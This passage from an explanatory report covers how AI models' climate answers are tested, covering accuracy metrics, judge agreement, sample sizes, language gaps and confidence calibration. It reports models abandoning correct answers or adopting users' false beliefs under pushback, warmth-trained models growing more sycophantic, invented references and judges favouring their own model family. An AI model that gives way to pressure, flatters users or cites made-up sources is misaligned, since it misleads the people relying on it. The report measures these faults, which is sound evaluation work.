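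VeriScore combines precision, the share of a text's claims that the evidence supports, with recall, which measures whether the text contains enough supported claims. If S is the number of supported claims, A the number of all claims and K the number expected of a good answer, then

P = S/A, R = min(S/K, 1), F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that K is the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in the same field. Suppose K is 16. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.62. An answer with two claims, both supported, has perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.22. A writer who has listed the claims a text should make can count how many of them appear, which is better than using K.

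Accuracy per claim is easy to confuse with accuracy per text. In *DeepFact* (2026), a sentence counts as contradicted if any of its claims is contradicted, and as inconclusive if none is contradicted but at least one is inconclusive. Applying such a strict rule to whole texts makes even accurate models look bad. If each claim has a 98 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, about a third of texts with 20 claims will contain at least one error.

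An unsupported statement is also different from a contradicted one. Bulian and colleagues had raters compare key statements from GPT-4's answers with the Wikipedia paragraphs it had selected. The paragraphs failed to support about 33 percent of the statements but contradicted only 0.4 percent. Many of the unsupported statements were probably true, and the search had missed the evidence. Support had almost no correlation with an answer's ratings for accuracy (0.03) or completeness (−0.02). Checking an answer's statements doesn't detect what it omits, so one answer had full support but scored only 1.6 for completeness.

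Claim checking also misses much framing drift, such as the overcautious "Warming may have played some part in this".

### Stance and relevance

A tester can measure how a rewrite changes a text's stance by scoring both versions on the same scale, for example from −2 (firmly against a claim or policy) to +2 (firmly in favour), and subtracting the original's score from the rewrite's. Raters should see the versions in random order, without knowing which is the original. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies such shifts in social media posts that models draft or polish. When a model writes a text from scratch, the answer key can provide the baseline score.

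The tester should report how many texts moved as well as the average shift. If two texts move by +1 and two by −1, the average is zero even though all four changed. The tester should also score certainty separately, because a text can stay on the same side while "very likely" becomes "possibly".

Relevance is best rated against the question rather than the general subject. A rater can list the parts of the question, tick those that the text answers and mark any sentence that helps with none of them. The invented answer about closing the blinds in a heatwave leaves at least part of its question unanswered and includes material that doesn't help answer it.

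Automatic scores tend to measure relevance more loosely. *CliME* (Borah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) used a composite score to rate what models wrote about climate posts on social media. A quarter of the score comes from a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be about climate. An answer about sea levels would probably do well on this part even if the user had asked about heatwaves.

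### Nearly the same words, opposite meaning

The automatic measures that need the least computation compare a generated text with a reference answer, but their scores can be badly misleading for disputed claims. Word overlap is the simplest of these measures. One version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together. "Warming has made heatwaves more frequent" and "Warming has not made heatwaves more frequent" contradict each other, but they share six of seven words and score 0.86. "Hot spells now occur more often as the planet heats up" means much the same as the first sentence, but it shares only the word "more" and scores 0.06.

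*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found that statements had an average overlap of 0.715 with minimally edited reversals and 0.062 with faithful restatements. People usually deny a claim by adding or changing a word, but they restate it by writing a new sentence.

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers that is supposed to capture its meaning. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave a higher similarity, 0.98, despite reversing its meaning.

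Embeddings can register negation to some extent. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* also reports 36 comparisons that adjust for how much the wording changed, and in 29 of them the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement did. But a tester who sets a pass mark for similarity doesn't make that adjustment, so a good paraphrase may fail while a denial passes. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that researchers use such similarity to score the correctness of answers, although it mainly reflects topic. Embedding similarity is better suited to finding duplicate questions or texts that are far off topic.

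### Agreement beyond chance

People and models can both read for meaning, but a tester needs to know how consistently they do it. Plain agreement can flatter a poor rater. If 6 percent of texts are faulty, a judge that approves everything will be right about 94 percent of them without finding a single fault. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept using the labels in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the judge that approves everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.94, so kappa is 0.

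In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a model judge and a person each sorted 521 pieces of bibliographic data into three categories, coded F, P and S.

| | Person: F | Person: P | Person: S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: F | 98 | 44 | 16 | 158 |
| Judge: P | 1 | 252 | 12 | 265 |
| Judge: S | 13 | 16 | 69 | 98 |
| Total | 112 | 312 | 97 | 521 |

The judge and the person agreed on 98 + 252 + 69 = 419 items, so p_o is 0.804. Chance agreement, calculated from the matching totals, is (158 × 112 + 265 × 312 + 98 × 97) ÷ 521² = 0.405. Kappa is therefore 0.399 ÷ 0.595, or 0.67. The judge chose F 158 times and the person only 112 times, so their disagreements lean in one direction, which kappa does not show.

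Researchers don't agree on how high kappa should be. The bibliographic study treats 0.70 as the usual mark for "substantial" agreement, while *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) applies that word to 0.68. It is more useful to compare a model judge's kappa with how well people agree with each other on the same task. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model judge and a human expert classified what happened to a claim after a user disputed it. Their kappa was only 0.52, but two human experts reached only 0.54. The judge was nearly as good as a second expert, and the categories were hard to apply.

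Raters also disagree about climate answers. Bulian and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can handle several raters and graded scales. For GPT-4's answers, it was 0.59 for accuracy, 0.36 for tone and 0.32 for specificity. The researchers advise against using three raters to judge a single answer but consider the method sound for comparing models across many answers.

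### Checking a model judge against people

Having three qualified people label each text is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. To validate the judge, at least two people label a sample of texts without seeing its labels, first separately and then together. The tester then compares the judge's labels with the ones they produced together.

*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with the norms of honest research, compared model judges with human labellers. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, with pairwise kappas of 0.85 to 0.89. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human consensus on 90.8 percent of the valid cases (kappa 0.857) and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5 percent (0.868), so each judge was about as reliable as another person. But the two models agreed more with each other (0.942 across the full set of responses), which suggests that they share some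 mistakes. Checking a judge against a second model is therefore no substitute for checking it against people. *FutureBench* (2026) checks its judge only against other models and states that no human took part.

*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) is the closest match in subject. Three meteorologists labelled 100 claims about the weather as supported, refuted or neutral. One of the model judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Judges and experts almost never gave a claim opposite labels ("supported" and "refuted"). Agreement was highest between the majority vote of three judges and the majority vote of the experts.

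How closely model judges agree with humans depends heavily on the task. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, report 98 to 100 percent agreement between GPT-5 and one human annotator, but the answers being judged were one sentence long, and for most of them the judge only had to compare the answer with a reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which agreement with experts ranged from 66 to 96 percent. It also cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. This is worrying for climate text, where the judge may have to catch a changed number or a missing "not". The validation sample should include such errors.

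Overall agreement can be high even when agreement on one dimension is low. In the study of responses to users with psychosis, the kappa between individual judges and the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the judge and the criterion. Accuracy, certainty, tone and relevance therefore each need a separate check. An agreement figure also applies only to what the annotators labelled. Borah and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92, but their two annotators judged whether descriptions matched social media posts, so the figure doesn't validate the composite score.

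Model judges may also be biased towards some models' writing. When Bulian and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a rater, it gave ChatGPT a higher accuracy score than Falcon-180B (4.18 against 4.03), while human raters scored Falcon-180B higher (3.81 against 3.48). GPT-4 generally rated OpenAI's models higher than people did, so testers should avoid having a model grade others from its own family. Such errors matter even more when the judge also decides which texts readers see.

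### How many texts to read

Suppose a tester reads 200 generated texts and finds 12 with a serious fault. The observed rate is 6 percent, but another 200 texts would probably give a different number. The Wilson method, a standard formula that works well for low rates, gives a 95 percent interval of about 3.5 to 10 percent for the true rate. Even with four times as many texts and the same observed rate (48 faults in 800), the interval would still run from about 4.6 to 7.9 percent.

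A model may still make errors even if a sample of its texts contains none. If a share p of its texts contain errors, the chance that n texts are all free of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 texts, this chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so a sample of 300 without errors is compatible with an error rate of one in a hundred. The 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 texts without errors.

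The same caution applies to validating a judge. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared a judge with 50 human judgments and found 68 percent agreement, with an interval of 54 to 80 percent. The lower end is only slightly above the 50 percent expected from choosing between two reports at random.

These calculations assume that the texts are independent and typical of real use. Ten drafts in reply to each of 20 questions make 200 texts, but a model that gets a question wrong in one draft may well get it wrong in the others. If all ten drafts for a question always succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is only 20. Adding questions therefore usually makes the estimate more precise than adding the same number of texts as extra drafts.

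A judge's mistakes also distort the measured rate of faulty texts, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. If 6 percent of texts are faulty, and the judge catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones, it will flag 0.90 × 6 + 0.05 × 94 = 10.1 percent. A tester who knows both rates from the validation can work back to the true figure: (10.1 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 0.06, or 6 percent.

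Comparing two prompts takes more texts than most people expect. If one prompt produces 12 faults in 200 texts and another produces 6, the difference could still be due to chance, because the 95 percent interval runs from the second prompt being about 7 percentage points better to 1 point worse. Testing both prompts on the same questions helps, because the tester can then concentrate on the questions where only one succeeded.

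## How accurate models are when the question is neutral

UNESCO and University College London (UCL) presented a broad test of models' climate accuracy at the COP31 conference in Antalya, Türkiye, on 16 November 2026. Their report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, covers up to 33 language models, nine climate and environmental datasets, 13 languages and 656 questions about climate policy. The researchers developed two of the datasets for the study, as Kitson reports in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026). Some tests used fewer models than others, and the language comparison used only five.

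The scores below come from neutral questions, where the user neither hints at an answer nor argues with the model's answer. They don't show how accurate models are when a user argues, because every model that the researchers challenged abandoned correct answers.

Global Issues describes the models as "leading" but doesn't name them. The strongest models of late 2026 probably came out too late to be tested, since a study of this size takes months to run and write up. Today's best models may score higher, though the study can't show by how much or on which tasks.

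### Facts and evidence

According to Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, the best models answered 88 to 96 percent of textbook-style questions correctly, depending on the test. A model that scores 88 percent gets about one question in eight wrong, which is three times the error rate of a model that scores 96 percent (one in 25).

High scores are unsurprising for such widely documented facts. Zhu and Tiwari (2023), in *Climate Change from Large Language Models*, found considerable climate knowledge in much older models, although some of it was out of date. Newer models can also be out of date on any figure that changes after their training ends, such as last year's emissions.

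The researchers then gave models a scientific claim and a piece of evidence and asked whether the evidence supported or contradicted the claim. The strongest models scored 71 to 77 percent. If those were the only two possible answers, guessing would score 50 percent, which would put the best models about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

This is harder than recalling a fact. In an invented example, the claim is "Heavy rain has become more intense over most land" and the evidence is "Rainfall records from one Alpine valley show no change since 1960." The two are compatible, because one valley can stay the same while most land changes, but a model that misses the difference in scope may label the evidence a contradiction. Knowing whether the claim is true doesn't help much with noticing that difference. People also disagree about such pairs, so some of the points models lose may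 reflect doubtful labels rather than mistakes by the models.

Asking a model whether a cited study supports a sentence is a similar task, so the result gives editors some reason to read the study as well.

### Two policies at once

The study's lowest scores were on climate policy. The researchers took the correct answers from En-ROADS, a simulator that calculates how policies and technologies would change emissions, energy systems and future warming. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that models did relatively well on the effects of individual policies. But they averaged only 33.8 percent when asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. Random guessing would score 33.3 percent.

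If W is the warming that a policy avoids, the question is about the sign of

I = W(A and B) − W(A) − W(B)

Suppose a carbon price alone would avoid 0.4°C of warming and a ban on new coal plants alone would avoid 0.2°C. Together they might avoid 0.45°C rather than 0.6°C, because the price would already have stopped many of the plants that the ban covers. I is then −0.15°C, and the answer is "less". Electric cars and clean electricity instead make each other more effective, because an electric car saves more carbon dioxide when its power comes from wind than when it comes from coal. Policies that act on unrelated emissions, such as protecting forests and sealing leaky gas pipes, have effects that roughly add up.

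A model can often answer a question about one policy if it knows only the direction or rough size of a single effect, which many documents state. The interaction between two policies depends on three effects (each policy's separate effect and their joint effect), and it is often smaller than any of them. In the carbon price example, a model that overestimated the joint effect by 0.2°C would answer "more" instead of "less". A model could reason about the mechanism instead of the numbers, but it would have to notice that both policies remove the same coal plants. A model is also less likely to have read the answer to a question about an interaction, because a list of 20 policies contains 190 pairs and few documents discuss any particular pair.

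The models may have scored this close to chance without guessing. A model that always answered "more", assuming that two policies must reinforce each other, would be right whenever "more" was the correct answer, which could easily be about a third of the time. The score is also an average across models, while the 88 to 96 percent and the 71 to 77 percent describe the best ones, so the drop from facts to policy looks steeper than it would for a single strong model. The answer key comes from one simulator with its own assumptions about prices, technology and growth. Another simulator might give different answers for some pairs, particularly where the joint effect is close to the sum of the separate effects and a small difference separates "less" from "the same".

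Even with these reservations, a writer shouldn't rely on a model's unaided answer about how two policies combine. En-ROADS is free online, so the writer can easily run the policies separately and together and report the result as that simulator's estimate.

### Open-ended explanations

Most of these questions have short answers, but people usually want an explanation. The UNESCO and UCL study was more favourable on explanations. Heath reports that climate scientists judged the models' open-ended answers to be comparable to PhD-level work.

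In *CLINB*, Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025) reached the same verdict on models from 2025. The team included Google DeepMind researchers and several climate scientists with leading roles in IPCC reports. From the logs of a climate chatbot, they took about 30 questions on each of six topics, including weather extremes, climate finance and ways to cut emissions. Scientists still debate the answers to 29 percent of the questions. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrote answers of about 500 words with references, without searching the web.

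The human competition consisted of "hybrid" answers. People, mostly PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, had edited drafts from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the team entered the best hybrid answer to each question. Raters then compared answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. The gap between two Elo scores gives the expected share of wins:

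share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

In the senior scientists' ratings, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1149 and the hybrid answers scored 910. A gap of 239 points means the scientists should prefer the model's answer about 80 percent of the time. But each score has a margin of error of more than 100 points either way, because the scientists repeated only 72 comparisons, all from cases where other raters had disagreed.

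Those other raters were a larger group of experts and a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts also preferred Claude Opus 4.1 to the hybrids, though by a smaller margin. They rated GPT-5 below the hybrids (906 against 1015), while the senior scientists and the model judge rated it above the hybrids. The researchers suspect that the experts disliked GPT-5's terse, mathematical style and had grown used to the style of Gemini and the hybrid answers, which they had spent weeks producing and rating. This is plausible, but it also means that a model's rank depended partly on who rated it. "PhD-level" in this study means as good as what young researchers produced with help from a weaker model. The study didn't compare the models with experts who wrote without AI.

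The references were much worse than the explanations. Between 10 and 25 percent of them were made up, depending on the model, and OpenAI's o3 was at the upper end. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the most references and the most valid ones. The researchers counted a reference as made up if its link was invalid. The true share of bad references could be higher, because a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. For some models, the automatic check failed to open up to half of the sources, often because of paywalls. The models had no web search, which probably made the references worse, and they are now more than a year old. Still, a correct and well-written explanation can come with a false reference, so an editor has to check the two separately.

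### The same question in another language

The researchers asked five models climate questions in 13 languages. The models scored about as well in Spanish, French and Portuguese as in English, but worse in several languages with less text online.

| Language | Average accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 11 |
| Hindi | 83.6% | 16 |
| Bengali | 83.6% | 16 |
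| Urdu | 81.4% | 19 |
| Swahili | 78.3% | 22 |

Models score ten points lower in Swahili than in English, so someone who asks in Swahili gets nearly twice as many wrong answers. Many speakers of the lower-scoring languages live in South Asia and East Africa, where climate change is already a serious threat, and they may have fewer local sources to check an answer against.

According to Kitson, the report explains that a model's accuracy in each language depends on how much good training text exists in that language, and that models don't necessarily work out the answer in English and then translate it. A model may have the right fact available in English and still get it wrong in Urdu.

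Models' accuracy also varies by region and language on topics other than climate. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and Santos, 2025) tested models on more than 23,000 questions about notable world and regional events. Models did better on events in richer and more developed countries, and their scores had a correlation of more than 0.7 with measures such as the Human Development Index. When questions were asked in the language of the region where the events happened, accuracy was substantially lower for languages with little training text. Both problems could reduce accuracy on a question asked in Urdu about a flood in rural Pakistan.

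An editor who publishes in one of these languages can ask the model the same question in English and compare the two answers. If they differ in substance, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because the model may make the same mistake in both languages.

### How sure the scientists are

A model can get a finding right and still misstate how confident scientists are in it. The usual test uses the IPCC's own confidence levels. In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences from the Sixth Assessment Report that end with a level in brackets, such as "(medium confidence)". They removed the level and asked models to restore it, choosing from low, medium, high and very high ("very low" hardly ever appears in the reports).

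The researchers set aside 300 of the sentences for testing. In the zero-shot test, a model received only the instructions and a sentence. In the few-shot test, it also received four solved examples, one for each level. GPT-4 got 44.3 percent right without examples and 47.0 percent with them. Two studies from 2025, *LLMs Performance Evaluation* and Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth's *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models. The first tested four GPT models with and without examples.

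| Who restored the levels | Year | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 25% |
| Three graduates without climate expertise | 2023 | 36% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 2023 | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 48.7% |
| Best of four GPT models, up to GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 51.33% |
| Small model trained on the other IPCC sentences | 2025 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 2025 | 89.3% |

Without web search, models improved only slightly in two years. With 300 sentences, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about six points either way, so even the difference between 47.0 and 51.33 percent could be due to chance.

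The IPCC's authors choose a confidence level after weighing the evidence in a whole chapter, and a single sentence shows little of it, so a score of about half doesn't mean that the models misunderstood half the science. Neither study by Lacombe and colleagues measured how well climate scientists would do under the same conditions. The wording of the sentences does contain some clues. When the researchers gave o3 all 300 sentences at once, it wrote a short program that chose "high" for those containing phrases such as "very likely" and "low" for those containing "unlikely". The program got 40.7 percent right, more than the three graduates did.

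The direction of the errors matters more for a writer than their number. All three models tested in 2023 overstated the certainty of low- and medium-confidence statements, as did nearly all the models tested in 2025. Text that a model writes from memory is therefore likely to present tentative findings as firmer than they are. Models also rarely declined to answer. In 2023 they said they didn't know in at most 4 percent of cases.

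Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48.7 to 89.3 percent. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right evidence, but a search could have found the answers themselves, because the IPCC's reports are online with the confidence levels printed beside the sentences. The result is therefore good evidence that models can look up a confidence level that experts have already assigned, which is what a writer usually needs, but weak evidence that they can judge how strong the research is.

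### Longer reasoning and vaguer words

Users can often choose how long a model reasons before it answers. Lacombe and colleagues varied this for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without reasoning, the model correctly identified 41.7 percent of the IPCC's confidence levels. Accuracy peaked at 45.0 percent with 64 to 192 tokens of reasoning, fell to 35.7 percent with 768, and returned to 41.7 percent at the maximum of 24,576. The model also became more overconfident at first, with its average confidence rising from 6 percent too high without reasoning to 21.3 percent too high with 384 tokens.

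A newer test points the other way. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, along with how confident they were in each answer, and scored them with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability of being right, and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better and confident wrong answers score worst. More reasoning generally improved the scores. Two models beat the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline of random answers with suitably low confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones.

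The two results are compatible, because the tests measure different things. Longer reasoning may expose a gap in a model's argument, which helps the model estimate whether its answer is right. But reasoning can't establish how many studies of Arctic rainfall exist or how well they agree. *ConfidenceBench* also tested more recent models, so the harm from long reasoning may have been a weakness of one model in 2025.

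Models also have trouble with words that express uncertainty. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared how models and people interpret probability words. The models ranked the words in much the same order as people do but assigned them higher probabilities, including negative words such as "unlikely". Neither using a larger model nor asking for an explanation reliably helped. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), models received numerical predictions and had to describe how likely and how uncertain the outcomes were. The models, including GPT-5.4, used a narrow range of moderate words whatever the numbers were. The researchers acknowledge that some of this caution may be sensible, because their scoring penalises a model for avoiding extreme terms.

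Both tendencies could distort a climate text. A model given a 97 percent probability may write "likely", and a model summarising an "unlikely" outcome may make it sound more probable than the IPCC meant. Neither study tested models on IPCC findings, but keeping the percentage range next to the term guards against both errors.

### Right on average, wrong on the map

In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) tested models on local temperatures, without web search. They asked for the average July temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 points on land, spaced one degree of latitude and longitude apart. They put each question to a model ten times and averaged the answers. The correct values came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

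The researchers summarised the errors as a root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √(average of (answer − correct value)²)

GPT-5 did best, with an RMSE of 3.5°C, a measure that gives large errors more weight. Most models were between 3 and 6°C, and they had learned the broad pattern of hot deserts, mild coasts and cold mountains. GPT-5's error was only 1.9°C in the lowlands but more than 11°C above 2,500 metres, where its answers were usually much too warm. A model specially trained on climate text came last, at 10.2°C, so a product's climate label doesn't guarantee more accurate answers.

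When the researchers gave the models only coordinates, without the country, region and nearest city, errors rose by 27 percent on average. GPT-5-mini's error rose from 3.7 to 5.6°C. Training text is much more likely to describe the summer weather in Nairobi than at 1°S, 37°E.

The researchers then asked how much July temperatures had changed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96°C of warming, close to the correct figure of 1.05°C, but its answers for individual places had almost no correlation with how much those places had actually warmed. A smaller model, Mistral Small 3.1, gave roughly 0.8°C nearly everywhere. A user could therefore have got a reasonable estimate from either model for the world's land as a whole, but would have learned almost nothing about how much a particular region had warmed.

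Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that few texts outside the scientific literature give temperature trends for particular places. They add that the models didn't piece a trend together from scattered mentions of a place over the years. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better, but such text is still scarce. The figure is easy to find in a temperature dataset, so a local newspaper should look it up and give it to the model rather than ask the model for it.

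### Is climate typical?

The closest comparison from another disputed field uses cancer classifications. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, groups substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer in people. Lacombe and colleagues removed the groups from a list of 1,053 entries and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to restore them, as they had with the IPCC's levels. It got 66.9 percent right without reasoning and 62.2 percent with maximum reasoning, compared with 41.7 percent in both cases for the climate sentences.

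Cancer hazards were easier, probably because "Asbestos, Group 1" is a short fact that many web pages repeat, while the IPCC attaches its confidence levels to long sentences that few pages quote. But the model was more overconfident about cancer. Its average confidence was 15.6 percent too high without reasoning and 35.6 percent too high after 320 tokens of reasoning, compared with a maximum of about 21 percent for climate.

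A model can name the correct IARC group for a substance and still describe its risk incorrectly. IARC lists the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic", which describes the evidence that it can cause cancer at some level of exposure. It doesn't mean that someone who eats food with traces of glyphosate will probably get cancer, and a model that confuses the two could frighten readers.

Climate looks fairly typical in other respects. The language gap also appears in questions about world events, and poor calibration in general-knowledge tests. Models seem to do well when many documents state the answer, and worse when the answer is local, recent or uncertain, or when they have to work it out. If this pattern holds for vaccines, models should do well on whether vaccines cause autism and worse on how quickly one vaccine's protection fades in one age group. This is an inference from the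 climate and cancer results, not a measured error rate for vaccines.

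## How answers change when the user disagrees or misleads

Many users say what they already believe, object to the model's answer, or paste in a document for it to consider. Any of these can change an answer that the model would otherwise have got right.

### Challenging a correct answer

A pressure test starts with a neutral question. If the model answers correctly, the tester sends an objection that contains no new information, such as "I don't think that's right." The model may then keep its correct answer, switch to a wrong one or express uncertainty.

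The tester should count changes to "wrong" and changes to "uncertain" separately. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the causes of warming correctly. After the user objects, it repeats 65 answers, gives 10 false ones and says in 25 cases that the matter is unclear, so its accuracy falls by 35 points. A second model that gives 35 false answers also loses 35 points, but it has told users more than three times as many falsehoods. Switching to "scientists are still debating this" is framing drift if the finding is settled, but it may be an improvement if the first answer was overconfident.

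Some answers change without any pressure because most products choose tokens with some randomness. The tester can measure this by copying each conversation and asking the model to answer again, without objecting. If 4 percent of answers change in the copies and 35 percent change after an objection, the objection accounts for about 31 percentage points.

### The UNESCO and UCL pushback test

The UNESCO and UCL researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. Global Issues reports that the challenges began with simple disagreement, then moved to claimed expertise and finally to fabricated evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this sustained pressure. According to Das, roughly eight in ten of the concessions came at the first disagreement.

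After such a fall, a model that started with 90 correct answers out of 100, a typical score for the best models on textbook questions, would have 55 to 59. The first challenge would overturn about 25 to 28 correct answers, or roughly three in ten, and later challenges would overturn six or seven more. The study's lead author at UNESCO told UN News that models can reverse their answers "in eight out of 10 of these cases", which is easy to mistake for eight in ten of all correct answers.

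The finding that every model gave way is also easy to misread, because it is true if each of the 15 models abandoned at least one correct answer. Heath writes that after repeated prompting every model "gave up on providing correct answers", but the model in the example still gets more than half of the questions right. Even a model that rarely gives way would probably do so at least once in a long test. If a model gives way on only 2 percent of its answers, and the answers are independent, it has a 99.8 percent chance of giving way at least once in 300 answers. The chance that 15 such models would all do so is about 97 percent. The fall in accuracy is therefore much better evidence of how easily the models give way.

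It is less clear how often the models went on to state something false. Global Issues writes that some models could be pushed into endorsing claims like "carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change", while Heath says every model endorsed such claims. Separate counts of wrong and uncertain answers would settle this, but the press accounts give only the overall fall.

The test also can't show that plain disagreement changes more answers than fabricated evidence does. Disagreement came first, so it overturned the answers that were easiest to change and left only the more resistant ones for the later challenges. A fair comparison would use each kind of challenge in a new conversation.

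### Firm and pliable models

An average over 15 models can hide large differences between them. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports separate results for 19 models on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, one at school level and one at graduate level. The researchers first asked each question neutrally. Whether the model answered correctly or not, a simulated user then suggested a wrong option that the model had not chosen. The table shows how often seven of the models adopted the suggestion.

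| Model | Right answers given up, school level | Right answers given up, graduate level | Wrong answers swapped for the user's, graduate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 51% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.4% | 12.7% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 13.2% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9% | 58.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.3% | 67.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.4% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |

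After a single objection, o3 changed 4 of its 1,148 answers to school-level questions, while Qwen2.5-7B changed 1,034 of 1,052. Newer models have replaced all of those tested.

Models gave in more often on the harder questions, and part of that may be reasonable. GPT-4.1 got only 41 percent of the graduate questions right. If each of its answers was either reliably correct or a random pick among four options, nearly half of its right answers were correct by chance, and there was little reason for it to stick to those. Guessing can't explain the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 88 percent right and still gave up two thirds of its right answers.

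Users can have this effect without arguing. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues put the false belief into the question, with a line such as "I am a geographer, and I believe the answer is B." On the graduate questions, o3 scored 83 percent, about the same as without the belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best score of all 19 models on the neutral version, fell from 88 to 53 percent, behind o3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone who looks only at neutral scores could therefore choose the wrong model for a public chatbot.

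The strongest models barely changed their answers on school-level science, while the climate study found a fall of more than 30 points on a subject where models usually do well. Several differences between the tests could explain this. The climate researchers challenged the models up to three times, with growing force, and their average may include weaker models. Zhang and colleagues counted only switches to the option the user named, so a switch to another wrong option counted as resistance. The multiple-choice format also has no "uncertain" option. Models may also treat an objection about climate as a political opinion and defer politely, though neither study tests this.

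Size doesn't explain the differences between models. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave up 62 percent of its right answers on the school questions, compared with 15 percent for the 32-billion version. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is how developers train models to please users, but comparing finished models can't establish that.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) varied only the models' training in an experiment published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote answers from real conversations in a warmer style that was meant to keep the content, then trained five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers. They asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

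| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm versions |
|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

A false belief could be as simple as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Such beliefs increased errors in the original models too, so the table shows only the errors that warmth added. When the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points. The study's headline figure, an increase of 10 to 30 points, is well above these averages and presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.

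Retraining can damage a model regardless of style, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. This is good evidence that something in the warm style caused the harm. It is less certain that friendliness itself did, because the warm answers also contained validating language, which may have taught the models to agree with people.

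The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. Asking for warmth in a system prompt can also make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tried this with two models in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with training, but errors still rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other when users stated false beliefs. An organisation that tells its climate chatbot to be friendly should therefore test it with users who repeat climate myths.

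### Evidence that looks genuine

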